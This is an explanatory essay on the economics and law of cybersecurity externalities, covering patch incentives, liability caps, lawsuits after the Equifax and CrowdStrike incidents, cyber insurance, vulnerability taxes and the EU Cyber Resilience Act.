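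Real attacks do not always fit Shim's division. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, points out that skilled hackers can use a poorly defended network as a stepping stone to a well-defended one. The thieves who robbed Home Depot in 2014 did something similar by getting in with a supplier's login. The attack was targeted, but better security at the supplier would have protected Home Depot, so the supplier had too little reason to spend. Shim also acknowledges that some hackers prefer well-defended companies because breaking into them brings more prestige.

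### Do attackers really move on?

When British banks began to require a PIN instead of a signature for card payments, fraud fell in shops but rose sharply at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card. According to Moore and Anderson, the banks had not expected criminals to find it so easy to copy British cards and use them abroad.

Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton found similar behaviour in 2007 when they monitored several thousand websites that imitated banks to steal passwords. Half the sites disappeared within 20 hours, but a substantial minority survived for many weeks. One gang periodically switched to a new seller of web addresses, where it registered hundreds under false names. Criminals also concentrate on the most careless internet providers and move on once a provider improves its security or shuts down.

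These cases show that attackers adapt, but not that protection merely moves the damage. Criminals who have to change methods lose time and money, and some may give up. The card fraud also moved mostly from one part of the banks' business to another, which gives banks a reason to protect the new weak point but does not make their spending harmful to other firms. None of these studies measured how much extra damage other firms suffered because one firm improved its security, which a test for over-investment would require.

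Adaptable attackers can also give a single firm a good reason to delay some security spending. In a model by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, a firm has many possible weak points and does not know which an attacker will find cheapest to use. It may sensibly protect a few, wait for an attack to reveal the weakest, and then fix that one. JPMorgan's large increase in security spending after its 2014 breach may therefore have been less irrational than it looked. Moore and Anderson conclude that this uncertainty can explain low spending as well as externalities can.

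Spending figures do not suggest that most firms are in an arms race. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025) cites an Italian survey in which the median firm spent €4,530 on cybersecurity, about 15 per cent of a typical worker's gross annual wages. That could be enough for a small firm with little to steal. Over-investment seems more plausible among banks and other attractive targets whose attackers study their defences.

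### Patches that nobody installs

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware struck more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries. NotPetya used the same flaw a month later. In *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, August, Dao and Kim (2018) argue that many users don't install patches because doing so is not in their own economic interest.

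Organisations have to test a patch before they rely on it, which usually costs around $1,000 per server, according to studies. The cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX lost $14 million because it had not properly tested a software update. Home users' main complaint about patching is the interruption.

In the model by August and colleagues, an unpatched user's risk rises with the share of other users who have not patched. Suppose installing a patch costs each user $500 and a successful attack costs its victim $2,000. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone launches an attack, and if they do, each unpatched user's chance of being hit equals the share of users who have not patched. If half the users have not patched, each of them has a 25 per cent chance of losing $2,000. Their expected loss is $500 each, the same as the cost of the patch, so they have no reason to install it.

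Each unpatched user also makes an attack slightly more dangerous for each of the other 50,000, which adds up to another $500. Leaving one computer unpatched therefore costs society $1,000, although its owner could patch it for $500. The average cost of patches and attacks would be lowest if a quarter of users were unpatched, at about $438 per user instead of $500.

Forcing everyone to patch would not help in this example, because it would cost $500 per user, the same as leaving them alone. Terrence August and Tunay Tunca compared several policies in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006). According to Government Technology, they found that making patching a condition of the user contract does not work. When both the security risk and the cost of patching are high, a rebate for users who patch is the best policy for proprietary software, both for the vendor's profits and for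 society. A vendor could therefore have a reason to offer one without government pressure.

Rebates are less useful when patching is so expensive that many users should not do it themselves. August and colleagues therefore propose that vendors charge for the right to refuse updates and give a discount to users who accept automatic ones. This can raise security and profits, because careless users must pay to stay unpatched. But it can leave society slightly worse off if automatic updates are already cheap and reliable, since the vendor may set prices that drive some users away.

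### Who is the polluter?

In the patching example, users who install the patch are safe, and those who do not endanger only one another. Each victim had the same choice to patch as the people who made the attack worse, whereas the fishery below the paper mill put no waste in the river. The harm is still an external loss, but a user who could have avoided it for $500 has a weaker claim to compensation than the fishery. The owner of a website flooded by a botnet could not have prevented the attack by installing the patch.

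The vendor's responsibility changes once a patch is available. Before then, its customers usually cannot remove the flaw themselves. Afterward they can, but they have to spend money on patching because of the vendor's original mistake. In the example, patches and attacks cost the 100,000 users $50 million in total. If the vendor could have found and removed the flaw for less than that before releasing the software, it was the least-cost avoider, even though every later victim had failed to install a patch.

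When attackers move on to easier targets, firms that protect themselves shift harm onto others. These firms may spend too much on security, and a tax on poor security could make that worse. A single denial-of-service attack can involve both too little and too much spending. The owners of hijacked cameras spend too little because the flood of traffic hits somebody else, although better security on the cameras would make the botnet smaller. An online shop may spend too much on defences that only send the flood to a competitor.

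## Does it matter whether the harm falls on a few victims or many?

The banks harmed by Home Depot's breach had a far better chance of making the company pay than most of the people whose data was stolen from Equifax. A bank that had to replace thousands of cards knew what the breach had cost it and could afford a lawyer, while most of the people affected by the Equifax breach could not say what they had lost, if anything. Neither group had a say in the security of the firm at fault.

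Harm can be concentrated in three ways. It can fall mainly on the firm and its customers, as it did at Binance, and the harm to the firm itself always gives it a reason to be careful. It can fall on a few victims who each lose a great deal, such as Delta, which put its loss from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million. Those losses give the firm a reason to be careful only if the victims, whether customers or strangers, can bargain with it beforehand or make it pay afterwards. Harm can also come in rare, very large events, which tends to weaken the firm's incentive to be careful because it cannot lose more than it owns.

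### One billion dollars, divided three ways

Suppose a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that costs other people $1 billion and costs the firm itself nothing. A precaution that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance. It would save the potential victims $5 million a year on average, so it is worth buying.

If a single company would bear the whole $1 billion loss, the precaution is worth $5 million a year to that company, which would willingly pay the $2 million itself. This is Coase's bargain between two parties. If the loss would fall on a hundred companies at $10 million each, the precaution is worth $50,000 a year to each. Forty of them could cover the $2 million by paying $50,000 each, but every company would rather leave it to the others. If the loss would fall on ten million people at $100 each, the precaution is worth 50 cents a year to each, which is too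 little for anyone to give up an evening to arrange a deal.

The economist Mancur Olson explained this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit. A group can also succeed if one member has enough at stake to act alone, like the larger company in the earlier example that paid for the code review. Large groups without such a member usually need compulsion or a benefit that only contributors receive.

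Card issuers have an organisation of this kind. Under Visa and Mastercard rules, a retailer's bank can owe money to card issuers after a breach, and the retailer normally has to cover it. After its 2014 breach, Home Depot paid at least $134.5 million to the card networks and banks, and another $25 million to settle with financial institutions. It set aside $19.5 million for cardholders. The banks bore most of the loss because they had refunded the fraudulent purchases, so organisation doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, thousands of institutions recovered about a third of an estimated $440 million in losses, mostly without having to prove their cases individually in court.

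Bargaining in advance also requires victims to know who might harm them. JPMorgan can list its suppliers, but an online shop does not know whose cameras will join the next botnet.

### Who sues afterwards

The threat of a lawsuit can replace a bargain if the victims would actually sue. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of winning full compensation. Suing costs a person $200 in fees and time, one of the hundred companies $2 million, and the single large victim $20 million. A person who has lost $100 would win $50 on average, which is less than the cost of suing, so nobody sues alone. A company that has lost $10 million would win $5 million on average, so all hundred sue.

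| Who bears the $1 billion | Average payment by the firm after a failure | What the precaution saves the firm each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million people, each suing alone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ten million people in one class action that settles for $4 each | $40 million | $200,000 |
| A hundred companies | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| One company | $500 million | $2.5 million |

The firm pays $2 million for the precaution only in the last two cases. It pays the same whether there are a hundred victims or one, because each of the hundred already has enough at stake to sue. The result also depends on the companies' chance of winning. If that chance were only 30 per cent, they would still sue, but the precaution would save the firm only $1.5 million, so the firm would not buy it.

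In the United States, the main remedy for small losses is the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The $4 in the table is roughly what Equifax agreed to pay per person affected by its data breach. In 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million over the breach, which affected about 147 million people. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash instead, but the fund for those payments held only $31 million, enough for 248,000 people. So many applied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned them to expect far less.

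Many of the 147 million people affected suffered no identifiable loss, so a payment of $4 each doesn't prove that Equifax paid too little. The total a firm pays affects its incentives more than who receives the money. Musser (2025) notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that penalties from the FTC and the American securities regulator do not compensate victims. These penalties can still make a firm more careful.

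In December 2026, customers sued Delta itself in federal court, alleging that weak security had exposed about 433,000 customer records (Manins 2026, *Delta hit by cyberattack; lawsuits claim passport info exposed*). Delta says the claims have no merit. A settlement at Equifax's rate would cost it about $1.7 million, a tiny fraction of what it says it lost because of CrowdStrike.

### Why large victims may recover nothing

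The table assumes that a company with a good case can recover its whole loss, but contracts often limit what it can recover. Suppose the firm's contracts with the hundred companies cap each claim at $100,000. None will spend $2 million to win $100,000, so the firm pays nothing, and the companies are no better off than the ten million people. Musser reports that American courts routinely enforce such caps, even in standard contracts that customers had no chance to negotiate. A cap is not always a sign of market failure, because a customer who understands it may accept it in return for a lower price, particularly if the customer can limit the damage more cheaply than the vendor.

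People who have no contract with the developer face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. Under this rule, someone whose carelessness costs another person money usually owes nothing unless it also causes physical injury or damages property. Courts have let people sue over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a computer chip. But developers are rarely liable for a program that halts a thousand businesses without hurting anyone. Musser concludes that they face "essentially no liability" for economic injuries such as lost business and the cost of cleaning up after a breach.

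When the parties are strangers, courts defend the rule by arguing that without it a moment's inattention could ruin even a wealthy firm. They argue that a vendor and its customer should settle the matter in their contract. Economists also defend the rule on the ground, set out by the legal scholar William Bishop in 1982, that a purely financial loss is often a transfer, like the online bookseller's missing sales. But the rule also blocks claims for real costs, such as the wages of staff who spend a week rebuilding computers.

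The rule varies by state. After thieves stole card data from the retailer Target, a federal court in Minnesota examined the law of eleven states and found that in six of them the rule did not, on its face, bar the claims.

Victims also have to prove that the breach caused their loss. Someone whose details have leaked from several companies can rarely show which leak led to a fraudulent loan. American federal courts also require standing, which means a person must have a concrete injury to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses. The federal appeals court for the western states has since ruled that even unnamed class members must show standing before a damages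 case gets past summary judgment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter* (2026). That will make very large classes harder to assemble.

The evidence of carelessness is usually in the defendant's files. In the combined lawsuits over a breach at Snowflake, a cloud storage provider, a judge had to order one of its clients, Ticketmaster, to hand over records of its investigation and its security spending. Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reports that the judge also fined the company $5,000 for abusing the process, an amount unlikely to deter such conduct.

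### The lawsuits after the CrowdStrike outage

Airline passengers were the clearest third parties in the July 2024 outage, and so far they have recovered nothing from CrowdStrike. They filed a class action in Texas, which let them combine their small claims, but a federal judge dismissed it in June 2025. According to a statement by CrowdStrike, the judge ruled that a 1978 law preventing states from regulating airline services blocks such claims even when passengers sue a software company instead of an airline. The appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons. The passengers, who say the delays caused them stress and physical injuries, then asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

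Shareholders did no better. A judge dismissed their suit in January 2026, and they did not appeal.

Delta had a larger loss and a contract with CrowdStrike. It sued in Georgia in October 2024, and in May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of the case to go ahead. News reports differed on how much of the case survived. Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) that Delta could pursue "much of its lawsuit", while Transportation Today reported in *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* that the judge had dismissed most of it.

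The most important surviving claim is that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than an ordinary mistake would imply. According to Stempel, the judge pointed to Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit whatever remains of the case to less than $10 million, under 2 per cent of Delta's claimed loss. Georgia courts generally refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so the outcome may depend on how careless CrowdStrike was. If the cap protects a firm from the consequences of ordinary but not gross carelessness, the firm has good reason to run a basic test but much less reason to test more thoroughly.

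Delta and CrowdStrike also dispute how much of Delta's loss CrowdStrike caused. The disruption to Delta's flights lasted five days, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, and other large American airlines recovered sooner. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta had turned down offers of help, and Microsoft suggested that Delta's older systems had slowed its recovery. Delta rejected this. If CrowdStrike and Microsoft are right, Delta was the least-cost avoider for some of the damage, and making CrowdStrike pay for all of it would give customers less reason to prepare for outages.

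In a quarterly report published in June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said that it and Delta were still gathering evidence, more than a year and a half after Delta sued. It had also offered settlements to certain customers, but it called the sums immaterial and expected its insurers to cover them entirely.

CrowdStrike's expenses from the outage, after insurance, were $60 million in the financial year that ended in January 2025 and $118 million in the next, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. It recorded another $18 million by the end of April 2026. The total of $196 million excludes the $60 million of revenue the company had expected to forgo. It is less than 4 per cent of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimates Fortune 500 companies lost, and it includes legal fees, which do not compensate victims.

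CrowdStrike could afford to pay far more. Its *Current Report* (2026) shows $5.01 billion in cash at the end of July 2026, ten times Delta's claim. CrowdStrike also reported keeping a larger share of its customers' business than before, which suggests that few customers left in response.

### When the firm cannot pay

A smaller firm's assets may limit how much it pays in damages. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if the damages it causes exceed its assets and insurance. Suppose the firm in the example has $50 million in assets and no insurance, and that every victim wins in court.

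The firm still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, or $10 million a year on average. The $2 million precaution halves the chance and saves society $5 million. But the firm can lose only its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000, and halving the chance saves it $250,000. It won't spend $2 million for that. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $400 million to lose.

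A judgment-proof firm has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose it could reduce the damage from $1 billion to $100 million by sending each software update to a few customers first. This would save society $9 million a year on average but save the firm nothing, since either event would bankrupt it.

Now suppose the same $10 million a year of harm came as ten incidents of $1 million each. The firm could pay for every one from its income, and halving their number would save it $5 million a year, so it would buy the precaution. Concentrating the same average harm in one rare event removes that incentive. Managers' limited time in the job makes this worse. If the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 95 per cent chance of leaving before it happens.

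In Shavell's model, a firm can lose only what it can pay today. Owners of a profitable company also stand to lose its future profits, so they may be more careful than the model predicts.

When NotPetya spread through M.E.Doc, the damage far exceeded what the software's Ukrainian maker, Linkos Group, could have paid. Musser thinks the company almost certainly could not have stopped such a capable attacker. If so, having more money at stake would have made no difference. Ukrainian police took a different view at the time, saying the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security.

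### How heavy is the tail?

Whether this problem is common depends on how much of the total damage comes from very large events. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme events are frequent enough to account for much of the total. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found a heavy tail in the number of people whose details each breach exposed. Among large breaches, the chance of exceeding a given size was inversely proportional to that size raised to the power of 0.7, so breaches above a threshold ten times as high were only about five times as rare.

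Suppose the cost of incidents followed the same pattern, from a minimum of $1 million up to a ceiling of $10 billion. A firm with $50 million could pay in full for about 94 per cent of incidents, but it would pay only about 17 per cent of the total damage, and the rest would fall on others. If the power were 2 instead of 0.7, the firm would pay 99 per cent of the damage.

The true figure for costs is probably less extreme than 0.7, because a breach of a hundred million records does not cost a hundred times as much as a breach of one million. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) also found a milder pattern in a decade of American breaches. A lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail but a stable average, described their sizes well, and the study found no increase in their typical size or frequency. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that companies'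 extreme financial losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. Estimates of the tail depend on a handful of events, so a single attack like NotPetya can change them considerably.

### What insurers reward and what they exclude

In principle, insurance can give a judgment-proof firm the incentive it lacks. If the firm had to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million a year, or $5 million with the precaution. The firm would then spend $2 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can verify the precaution and lowers the premium for it. The firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because it would pay $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000.

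Early cyber insurance rewarded firms only roughly for being careful. Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues examined the policies and pricing rules that American insurers had filed with state regulators, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019). Some insurers charged a flat rate. Others set a base price from the customer's revenue or assets, then adjusted it for the customer's industry and answers to security questions. An insurer can use a questionnaire to find out whether a firm has a backup system, but learns little about whether the system works.

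Insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware claims around 2020. Many began to require a second login step, and in 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had allegedly misdescribed how it used one. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns companies that insurers can treat statements in an application as promises and refuse a claim if a statement proves untrue. So insurers reward some precautions, mainly ones that are simple to check. There is much less evidence on how many breaches this has prevented.

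Most of these rewards also go to the potential victim. Eight insurers shared United Airlines' cyber cover, and United says seven of them paid their part of its claim for the CrowdStrike outage. It is suing the eighth, Homesite, for $5 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite has asked a court to rule that it owes nothing, arguing that United would be recovering the same loss twice (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026). The insurer says third parties have already compensated the airline in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

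United's insurer can give it a discount for having spare systems but cannot give CrowdStrike one for testing its updates. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the customer's right to sue the vendor, but any cap on liability in the customer's contract still applies. CrowdStrike's own insurers have reason to reward careful testing only to the extent that CrowdStrike might have to pay someone. Insurance therefore gives a vendor no added reason to test where contracts and courts have already removed its liability.

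Claims can also take years. In January 2026 a Texas court interpreted Southwest Airlines' cyber policy broadly, in the airline's favour, in a claim over a 2016 computer failure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win*.

Insurers are most cautious about events that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $20 million in any year is below 1 in 500. If all 1,000 companies depend on one supplier that has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the average is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred, so it has to keep $1 billion available or refuse the risk.

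Many insurers refuse to cover some losses that could hit many policyholders at once. Policies commonly exclude failures of the power grid and the internet. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members that from March 2023 their standalone cyber policies would have to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The change followed Merck's long dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya cyberattack, which had shown that older war exclusions might not apply to such attacks. These exclusions keep insurers solvent, but they leave uninsured the same rare events that a firm without enough assets to pay the damages already has reason to ignore.

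### Many customers, one supplier

Companies increasingly run the same software, so one failure can reach many of them. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security experts compared reliance on Microsoft to planting a single crop that one disease could wipe out. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage hit less than 1 per cent of Windows computers, but these included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals.

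Dependence on one supplier can make security cheaper while weakening the incentive to provide it. Suppose a hundred companies each run their own system, and each system has a 1 per cent chance a year of a failure that costs its owner $10 million. Halving that chance is worth $50,000 to each company. If it costs $2 million per system, no company will pay for it, and none should, since each bears its own losses and there is no externality.

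Now suppose all hundred companies move to one supplier whose system also has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Expected losses are still $10 million a year, but a single $2 million precaution protects everyone and cuts those losses by $5 million, so it has become worth buying. The supplier bears little of the loss, though, if its contracts limit its liability or if it has only $50 million to pay out. Losses that were private to the companies are now external to the supplier, so the companies have to find a way to make it act.

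Sometimes the missing precaution would cost very little. Musser cites Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier's argument that CrowdStrike's faulty update would not have caused a major failure if the company had sent it to 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone. Customers could ask for staged releases in their contracts, but a hundred of them would have to agree to do so, unless one is large enough to insist alone.

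A supplier may neglect a simple precaution even when it stands to lose heavily from an attack. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which handles payments and claims for much of the American health system, by using stolen login details on a remote-access service that lacked a second login step. Pharmacies could not process prescriptions normally, and many hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, one of the largest companies in the world, estimated that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year. JPMorgan, which also had much to lose, had left one server without a second login step in 2014.

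## Which remedies for pollution work for software?

UnitedHealth already stood to lose billions from an attack on Change Healthcare, so a tax on weak security would have given it little extra reason to be careful. A camera maker, by contrast, loses almost nothing when its products become part of a botnet. Governments limit pollution with charges, tradable permits, lawsuits, technical standards and compulsory disclosure, and people have proposed a version of each for software. Sales (2013) argued in *Regulating Cyber-Security* that legal scholars, who had mostly treated attacks as crimes or acts of war, should borrow from environmental and public health law. Those remedies depend on information that is fairly easy to get for smoke but often missing for software.

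### Charging for flaws

The American scheme for sulphur dioxide, which started in 1995, required power stations to have an allowance for every ton they emitted, and the government limited the total. Stations that could cut emissions cheaply did so and sold their spare allowances to stations that could not. Camp and Wolfram wanted a similar market in vulnerability credits.

Suppose two companies each run 100 servers that lack an important patch. One can patch a server for $50, but the other has old, fragile programs and would have to spend $500. A government that wants to halve the number of unpatched servers gives each company 50 credits and requires a credit for every server left unpatched. The first company patches all its servers for $5,000 and sells its credits to the second for between $50 and $500 each. If each company had to patch 50 servers instead, the total cost would be $27,500.

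The saving is real only if an unpatched server is equally dangerous wherever it is. A ton of sulphur dioxide also does more damage in some places than in others, but the difference between an unpatched server at a bowling club and one at a hospital is probably much greater.

The example also depends on a flaw that everybody knows about. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues from the theory of computing that the number of undiscovered flaws may be practically unlimited. An inspector can count only flaws that somebody has found, and taxing those would discourage people from looking. At $10,000 a flaw, a vendor that pays a team to search its code and finds 100 flaws would owe $1 million, while a vendor that hardly looks and finds ten would owe $100,000, even though its product may be more dangerous. A mill can't lower its tax this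 way, because an inspector can measure its waste without its help.

Camp and Wolfram conceded that "pricing without payment is meaningless", but mostly left open how a government would collect the money.

David Rice, whom Apple hired as its head of security, proposed taxing software that does badly in security tests. According to ITPro's *Could a vulnerability tax work?*, testers would run known attacks against each program and give it a rating like a car's crash-test score. Buyers would then pay more for insecure software and change their habits. Basing the tax on tests avoids punishing vendors that search for flaws. But attackers, unlike car accidents, adapt, and they would look for whatever the test had left out. No government appears to have adopted either scheme.

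A different market did appear, in which companies pay people to find flaws, whereas Camp and Wolfram's credits would have charged people for having them. In October 2005, for example, the technology company 3Com bought details of an unknown flaw from an anonymous hacker, as Camp reported the following year. Most of the buyers sold security services, which Camp saw as a problem. Once such a company has protected its own subscribers, it gains if the flaw leaks, because non-subscribers then see what a subscription is worth.

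Camp also described a bounty that a vendor could offer for flaws in its software, starting at perhaps $10,000 and rising until someone claimed it. An unclaimed bounty roughly measures security. If a vendor offers $100,000 for a serious flaw and nobody collects, finding one probably costs more than that, unless a criminal or a spy agency is paying more. The vendor still has no reason to set the bounty high enough to protect strangers. Camp proposed a single buyer, probably the government, that would share the information it bought with everyone.

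### Regulate the maker or fine the owner?

A government that cannot measure flaws in advance could fine a device's owner after the device is used in an attack. It could also require manufacturers to build in more security from the start. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues, 2019) compares these policies for devices such as cameras, whose hijacking hurts neither the maker nor the owner.

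In the model, the chance that an attacker hijacks a device is e^−(c + kh), where c is what the maker spends on security, h is the owner's effort, and k is how effective that effort is compared with the maker's. If k is 2, a dollar's worth of the owner's effort protects the device as well as two dollars of the maker's spending. The regulator wants as few hijacked devices as possible but must leave the maker a minimum profit, since otherwise the industry would block the policy.

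Suppose a device with no security is certain to be hijacked, and every $10 the maker spends on security cuts the chance of hijacking by 63 per cent. Suppose the industry will tolerate a burden of $20 on each sale. Under a security standard, the maker spends all $20 on engineering. Under a fine on owners, the $20 is made up of the trouble owners take and the fines they still expect to pay, since both make the device less attractive to buy.

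| Owner's effectiveness compared with the maker's | Devices hijacked under a $20 standard | Devices hijacked under a fine that costs owners $20 on average |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| One and a half times | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Twice | 13.5% | 5.0% |

In this example, the fine does better only if owners are at least one and a half times as effective as the maker at preventing attacks. They need this advantage because even careful owners sometimes have to pay the fine. An owner who is exactly as effective as the maker spends $10 on precautions and expects to pay another $10 in fines, so only half of the burden goes toward security.

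In this comparison, Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat fines more harshly than Pigou would have. They count a fine as a full loss because it reduces the maker's sales, but the money goes to the government, which could use it to cut other taxes.

When owners differ in skill, the best policy may combine a standard with a fine, though one of the two alone can come reasonably close if the regulator accepts a somewhat lower profit for the maker. Training the least skilled owners can raise the share of hijacked devices. Suppose half the potential buyers don't know how to secure a camera and don't buy one because they fear the fine. After a little training, they may decide to buy, and their cameras will be less secure than the ones already in use.

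For household devices, the evidence favours regulating the maker. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 40 per cent of people warned of a security problem fixed it within two weeks. Owners can choose a strong password only if the maker has allowed for one, and they cannot install a patch that the maker never wrote.

### Lawsuits or rules set in advance

Fines and standards both need an official to decide what counts as good security. Liability leaves more of that decision to the firm, which pays for the harm if it chooses badly. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation. Firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks, which favours liability. Regulation works better when a firm can't pay the damages it would owe or when its victims are unlikely to sue.

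Suppose a thorough security review costs $1 million and would prevent $200,000 of expected harm from a video game or $5 million from a hospital's records system. A regulator who can't tell the products apart must require the review for both or for neither. If vendors are liable for the harm, the game's maker skips the review and the hospital's supplier pays for it, provided that the supplier has enough money to lose and the hospital can win in court. A nearly bankrupt supplier has too little to lose, so it skips the review even though the review would prevent far more harm than it costs. Governments can combine regulation and liability by setting a modest compulsory standard for every vendor and using liability to make the riskier ones do more.

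Shavell reached that conclusion in a formal model, and so did the economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson. Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, doubts that either half of the combination works well here. Firms hide the harm that insecurity does, so regulators don't know how large it is, and firms often escape paying for the harm they cause. A 1999 law requires American banks to keep written security programmes, but Moore calls security by compliance "at best a qualified failure". In one case, researchers used paper clips to break into card PIN entry devices that had been certified as "tamper-proof".

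Moore also fears that liability would slow innovation and frighten away the volunteers who write free software. A student might not contribute code to Linux, the free operating system, if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit years later.

A court would also have to decide how many flaws are too many, since no large program is free of them. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer and policy scholar, examined the existing law on warranties, negligence, defective products and certification, and found that all of it led to this question. Schneier on Security's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) describes Dempsey's proposal, under which a vendor would be liable for well-known, avoidable mistakes in the product, such as a password written into the code. If an attacker used a flaw that was hard to find, the vendor could escape liability by showing that it had followed good development practices.

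### Why full liability can produce too many patches

Making the vendor pay for all the damage seems closest to Pigou's tax. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, shows why this can go wrong when a vendor can either prevent attacks from the start or find and fix flaws later. Later fixes depend on customers, who must spend time and money protecting themselves once the vendor tells them about a flaw.

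Suppose a flaw would do $20 million of damage to 100,000 customers. The vendor can remove it before release for $3 million, or issue a patch later for $500,000. Each customer would spend an hour, worth $50, installing the patch. Either choice prevents all the damage. Even a vendor that is liable for all the damage will choose the patch, because it saves $2.5 million. But the customers' time is worth $5 million, so the patch costs society $5.5 million in total, compared with $3 million for removing the flaw before release.

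In Lam's model, a vendor under full liability spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on looking for flaws after release. The best policy combines a minimum standard for prevention with liability for only part of the damage. The standard makes the vendor do the preventive work, and partial liability reduces its incentive to look for flaws whose repair would cost customers more than it is worth. The result is the same whether the vendor pays its customers or the government.

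Lam assumes that courts can see how much the vendor spent on each kind of security, and that attackers don't choose their targets. Neither assumption is very realistic. Still, customers do spend unpaid hours on patches, and a liability law that covers only damage from attacks would leave those hours out.

### A law that would miss CrowdStrike

Most American proposals for software liability apply only when an attacker has used a vulnerability. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a cyber strategy, drafted a statute of this kind in 2020. Musser pointed out in the *New York University Law Review* in November 2025 that nearly all such proposals would, oddly, treat Linkos Group and CrowdStrike differently. Linkos could be liable for the damage from NotPetya, because Russian military hackers spread it through the company's accounting software. CrowdStrike would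 be left out, because its update contained an ordinary bug that no attacker used.

The reformers wanted to limit liability to vulnerabilities because they sought to protect the country against foreign hackers and feared that liability for every bug would ruin software companies. Musser replies that programmers can't always tell whether a bug is also a vulnerability. Musser also argues that the limit would encourage vendors to rush out patches for minor vulnerabilities, even if the patches might crash customers' computers, because vendors would be liable for the vulnerabilities but not for other bugs.

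The point about CrowdStrike is stronger than the one about Linkos. Most proposals would still make liability depend on whether the vendor had taken reasonable care, so a firm that could not have stopped Russian military intelligence should win its case. CrowdStrike, by contrast, would not have to explain why it had not tested its update on a few computers first.

Musser would make developers liable for all kinds of bugs, but only to people who have a contract with them or something close to one. Courts already treat lawyers and accountants in roughly this way when careless advice costs a client money. The limit keeps a developer from facing claims from everyone a failure affects. The rule would help Delta against CrowdStrike, but not Delta's passengers or an online shop flooded with traffic from hijacked cameras, so third parties would still bear the harm that most resembles pollution.

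### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating makers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, including baby monitors. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027. From then on, any products makers sell must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Makers must also provide free security updates, normally for at least five years, and limit the harm their products can do to other devices and networks. This last duty protects third parties such as Dyn, which no customer would pay to protect. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

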